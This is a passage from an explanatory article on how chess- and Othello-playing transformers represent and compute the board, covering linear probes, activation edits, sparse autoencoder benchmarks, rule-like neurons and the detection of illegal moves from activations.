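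These findings come from a different part of the network than the successful edits, which may be why the two seem to conflict. Balogh and Jelasity read the board only from the last layer, and they did not edit the activations. When Karvonen edited one layer at a time in the 8-layer network, the best result, 85.5% legal moves, came from the layer just before the one where the probe is most accurate. Editing the last layer gave only 42.5%, about the same as no edit. In the 12-layer network, Davis and colleagues found that edits worked best between layers 3 and 7 and less well after that, although their probes were most accurate at layers 7 and 8. Later edits probably work less well because the network has already used the board to work out its move. The board that a probe finds in the last layer may therefore no longer affect the move, even if the same information mattered earlier.

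The probe's board would have ruled out some of the illegal moves, which suggests that the network can represent the position correctly and still break the rules. This also fits the most common errors, which included attempts to move a piece that was blocked or had to stay where it was, and mistakes such as illegal castling or jumping over another piece. A network that misapplied the rules could make any of these errors even if it had every piece in the right place. Karvonen's edits show that the board in the middle layers influences the choice of move in positions from human games, but a network can use its board without reliably following the rules of chess.

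## How the networks compute a board, and what sparse autoencoders recover

A linear probe finds only a property that a researcher has chosen in advance, such as a knight on f3, and labeled in thousands of positions. Nobody has a full list of the properties that a network trained on ordinary language represents, so researchers also want methods that find them without labels. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are one such method, and researchers can use board games to check their results. Probes also don't show how a transformer computes the board from a list of moves, a question researchers have studied mostly in Othello-GPT.

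### Grading sparse autoencoders against a known board

An SAE approximates each activation vector x with features from a large dictionary:

x ≈ f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₙ(x)dₙ + b

Each d is a fixed direction, each f(x) is a non-negative number giving the strength of the corresponding feature on this input, and b is a constant. Training rewards a close copy of x and penalises the total strength of the features, so most of them are zero on any one input. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something a person would recognise.

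Researchers can measure how closely an SAE reconstructs a network's activations and how few features it uses, but neither number shows whether the features match what the network represents. This is hard to check on ordinary language, so Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used board games, where the true position is always known. They trained more than 500 SAEs on the 8-layer Chess-GPT and as many on the synthetic Othello-GPT, all on the residual stream after the sixth layer, with dictionaries of 4,096 or 8,192 features.

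For chess, the answer key has 768 properties, one for each kind of piece on each square. For Othello it has 128. The first of the two metrics, coverage, measures how well single features match single properties. For the property "the player to move has a knight on f3", Karvonen and colleagues treated every feature in the dictionary as a detector that fires above some threshold, and calculated its F1 score:

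F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of a feature's firings that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases in which the feature fires. A property's score is the highest F1 that any feature reaches, and coverage is the average of these scores over all properties. One feature they found detects this knight with a precision above 0.95.

The other metric, board reconstruction, measures how much of the board can be recovered from all the features together. Using 1,000 games, Karvonen and colleagues listed the properties that each feature detects with at least 95% precision. In another 1,000 games, they placed a piece on a square whenever any feature listed as detecting that piece there fired, then calculated the F1 score of the resulting board, ignoring empty squares. The table gives the best scores.

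| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on an untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A coverage of 0.48 doesn't mean the SAE found 48% of the properties. Suppose three features each fire on a different third of the positions with a knight on f3, perhaps because each also requires a certain arrangement of pawns, and none fires without the knight. Each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3, which gives an F1 of 0.5. The property would count as only 0.5 toward coverage, although the three features together find every such knight. Such splitting would explain why reconstruction is so much higher than coverage in both games.

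The linear probes score at least 0.98 on the same activations, so the activations contain board information that the SAEs miss. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that SAEs don't capture everything the networks encode about the board. However, the comparison favours the probes, which were trained on labels for exactly the properties being tested. Low coverage also doesn't show that the SAE's features are wrong, because the network may use combinations of pieces that aren't among those properties. Reconstruction depends on the rule for turning features into a board, and a different rule might recover more.

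SAE results also depend on how closely a feature must match the board to count. In a 2024 report that Cao and colleagues cite, Robert Huben and colleagues applied SAEs to Othello-GPT and found only 9 of 180 board features. That is a much worse result than a reconstruction score of 0.95, which lets many imperfect features contribute to one board.

The benchmark is also relevant to the mine/theirs encoding, for which the evidence in chess was weak. Karvonen and colleagues report that the interpretable features typically describe the board relative to the player to move, as in "my king is pinned" rather than "the white king is pinned". SAEs are trained without labels, so nobody built in this distinction. The benchmark scores don't test it, however, because the researchers avoided complications from it by reading activations only just before White's moves.

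The new metrics revealed differences between SAEs that had scored the same on older measures. For example, SAEs with 8,192 features did better than those with 4,096. Karvonen and colleagues also introduced p-annealing, which gradually changes the training penalty to something closer to a count of active features. It brought standard SAEs roughly level with a design that needs more compute. They acknowledge that their metrics apply only to chess and Othello, that they chose the properties themselves, and that a good score doesn't show that the features are useful for other work.

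Even a perfect benchmark score can mislead. In a follow-up on Chess-GPT, *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT*, Kutasov and Steinberg examined 30 features that the benchmark had rated as perfect detectors of check. Some were more specific, such as one that responded to checks from a knight and another that responded to checks from a rook or queen at the side. PGN marks a check with a plus sign, as in "Nd4+", although the position already shows whether the king is in check. When Kutasov and Steinberg left the sign out, the 30 features almost never fired.

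These features therefore seem to depend at least partly on the plus sign that marks check in the text. The benchmark could not reveal this because the sign and the check always occur together in its games. The network itself has other information about check. When a plus sign comes next in a game, the network predicts it about 97% of the time. With the sign removed, about 60% of the network's moves were still legal, down from nearly 100%. Kutasov and Steinberg would have expected a larger drop if the network had ignored the check altogether. The features also affect its play, since artificially raising their activations made a king move more likely. The project took five days, and Kutasov and Steinberg warn that their code may contain bugs.

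### Why the network cannot update its board move by move

Othello-GPT has only eight layers, while the obvious way to track an Othello board takes up to 60 sequential updates in a full game. Each update starts from the board after the previous move, adds the new disc and flips the trapped ones.

The number of layers matters because a layer's attention can read what the previous layer produced for earlier moves, but not what the same layer or later ones produced for them. Suppose the board after move 20 is complete at layer 4. Layer 5 could then use it to complete the board after move 21, layer 6 could do the same for move 22, and layer 7, the last one (the numbering starts at zero), for move 23. No layer would be left for move 24. Walker and Lyons explain that recurrent networks don't have this problem because they carry a stored state from each move to the next. A transformer instead looks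 back over the whole list of moves every time, and the earlier boards it can use are only partly worked out.

A network can work out which squares are empty without updating the board move by move. Discs never leave an Othello board, so a square is empty unless it held a disc at the start or appears earlier in the transcript. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* traces this computation to the first layer, where some attention heads (the separate units in an attention step) pass on which squares players have already used. Working out who owns each disc is harder, because whether a disc flips depends on who owns the other discs in the line, and those may have flipped many times themselves.

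### A bag of heuristics

In a 2024 report, Jennifer Lin, Jack Schonbrun, Karvonen and Can Rager argued that Othello-GPT works out ownership with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of separate rules that each cover a small part of the board and are usually but not always right. Their main example is neuron 421 in layer 1, one of the 2,048 units in that layer's MLP. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* describes its rule as follows:

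If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are not empty, push B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".

A4 is on the edge of the board, and the other three squares run inward from it. A disc on A4 often traps the discs next to it, which then belong to the player who has just moved and are "theirs" from the next player's point of view. The rule doesn't need to check D4, because it is one of the four central squares that hold discs from the start.

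The check on B4 involves a second neuron, number 377 in layer 0. Three attention heads carry forward the information that a player has used B4. If this signal is missing when someone plays A4, neuron 377 fires and keeps neuron 421 from firing.

The rule doesn't depend on whether the discs in the line flipped. The player who moved at A4 may have trapped discs in another direction, leaving C4 with its old owner. In a sample of 50 games, neuron 421 did not fire in the six where B4 or C4 was empty, and it fired in the other 44. In seven of those 44, at least one of the two discs still belonged to the next player, so the rule was right about both squares in the remaining 37 (84%). Later layers corrected all seven errors. In one game, a probe classified C4 as "theirs" at layer 2, was ambiguous at layer 3, and correctly classified it as "mine" at layer 4.

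Even when the neuron is right, it only partly determines the network's reading of a square. In the game where the researchers found it, its rule accounted for 20 to 25% of the change in the network's reading of C4. Lin and colleagues proposed that many such rules add up to an accurate board, which fits their observation that the probe's readings of individual squares often rise and fall over the first five layers. They called this bag of heuristics their best guess and could not rule out that the network also learns a single compact algorithm.

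Neuron 421 makes errors that an exact check would avoid, and its rule doesn't carry over to other parts of the board. This is better evidence for heuristics than the large number of local rules, which is not in itself evidence against an algorithm. A network with few layers has to do many things in parallel, so even a textbook method for finding flips would look like a list of separate checks for each line of the board.

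### Testing the rules

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), Singh, Wen and colleagues, including Karvonen and Rager, automated the search for neurons that follow rules. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict its activity from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the contents of squares, the latest move and the discs that it flipped. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity (an R² above 0.7) for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or 45%.

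A tree could predict a neuron's activity well even if the neuron had no effect on the network's moves. Singh and colleagues therefore replaced well-predicted neurons with the outputs of their trees, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing the same neurons, especially those in layers 5 and 6, made its predictions much less accurate.

They also tested individual rules. A move to H3, for example, may be legal because of discs on a diagonal or in a row. If the trees are correct, switching off the neurons for the diagonal should lower the probability of H3 more when only the diagonal makes it legal than when only the row does. Singh and colleagues ran this comparison for all 60 playable squares. The table shows how often the move's probability fell below a given share of its original value.

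| Squares | Fell below | Pattern that the neurons detect | Other pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 | 1% | 5.8% | 1.5% |
| All 60 | 10% | 28.7% | 9.4% |
| 48 outside the centre | 1% | 7.7% | 0.76% |
| 48 outside the centre | 10% | 34.4% | 7.9% |

The effect is up to ten times as common for the pattern in the trees, which is good evidence that these neurons follow the rules in the trees. However, even outside the centre, about two thirds of the moves kept more than a tenth of their probability with the neurons switched off. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms must also contribute. Some may be rules too long for their trees, since four questions can't cover a line of five or more squares.

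The well-described neurons are also concentrated in layers 5 and 6, where the network mostly turns a board into legal moves. The earlier layers, which work out the board, seem to rely on more distributed computations. The 913 neurons are therefore some evidence that Othello-GPT finds legal moves with rules, but only weak evidence about how it works out who owns each disc.

Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, studied that earlier stage and proposed that attention copies each disc's owner from previous moves. Hazineh and colleagues had found that some attention heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's. Such heads can copy an owner correctly even though "mine" and "theirs" swap after every move. Maar suggests that a head computes roughly a weighted average of a disc's past owners, with more weight on recent moves and on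 moves that flipped the disc.

This would let the network correct mistakes without starting from a finished board. In one game, the network's board after move 18 wrongly had a white disc on D3. At the next move, attention in layer 1 changed it back to black, probably by drawing on move 16, when the disc had flipped to black. Across 64,000 games, a simplified version of the mechanism matched the real attention layers on who owned a disc 81.8% of the time. Maar calls the simplified version a rough approximation of what those layers do.

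Copying doesn't account for new flips, which Maar expected to find in the MLPs. Maar looked for neurons that each detect an exact flip, such as one disc trapped in a certain direction up to a certain square, and then disabled every neuron except those matching the current move. If these neurons computed the flips, the ones left active should have flipped the correct discs. The results were no better than with all the neurons disabled, except in later layers, where many neurons remained active.

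Maar considers this mild evidence against the bag of heuristics and notes that a bug could have caused it. The result is stronger evidence against neurons that follow exact rules than against neurons that follow loose ones. Neuron 421 doesn't identify which discs flip, so a test for exact flips could miss neurons like it. Both accounts can also be partly right, with attention supplying an approximate board from earlier moves and many imprecise neurons adjusting it.

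### Computing a chess board

Much less work has gone into how a network computes a chess board. In *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations*, Mei pointed out that earlier studies had found these representations without explaining how they arise. Mei studied a GPT-2-style transformer trained on PGN games and proposed an algorithm by which it computes the board.

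To find out what stands on f3 in chess, a network can usually look for the latest move that ended there, because pieces don't change owner and only pawns can change kind. It also has to check whether the piece has since left. PGN usually omits the starting square, so if a knight moved to f3 and "Nd4" comes later, the answer depends on where the player's other knight stands. That depends mainly on earlier knight moves. Othello doesn't allow this shortcut, because a disc's owner can depend on a long chain of flips all over the board. A chess network may therefore need fewer rounds of correction, though we can't tell from the rules alone whether trained networks use the shortcut.

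### Detecting illegal moves

Cao and colleagues asked whether illegal moves can also be detected from Othello-GPT's activations. They distinguished three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, playing on an empty square without trapping any discs, and playing a move that would be legal only for the other player. Linear probes trained on labelled examples could separate legal moves from illegal ones and the three kinds from each other.

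They then built a detector that needs no examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the residual stream after layer 5 shifts from one move to the next:

d_t = ‖z_t − z_(t−1)‖

Here z_t is the residual stream at move t. Cao and colleagues compared the length of each step with the usual length at that point in 2,000 legal games. The detector gives a move a high score if, by this standard, the four steps starting at that move are shorter than the four before it. It can therefore score a move only after three more moves.

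The detector's AUROC was about 0.68, compared with 0.5 for guessing. AUROC is the probability that a random illegal move scores higher than a random legal one. The detector did best on moves that trapped no discs, at about 0.76, and worst on moves to occupied squares, at about 0.60. Cao and colleagues also measured the steps in the features of eight types of SAE. Several did better than the raw activations, and the best, a gated SAE, reached about 0.75.

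This gives SAEs a practical use that the 2024 benchmark didn't test. But even with the best of the eight, a legal move still outscores an illegal one about a quarter of the time. The link between short steps and illegal moves is only a correlation. Cao and colleagues didn't test whether pushing the activations towards a rule violation would make the network play an illegal move, leaving that for future work.
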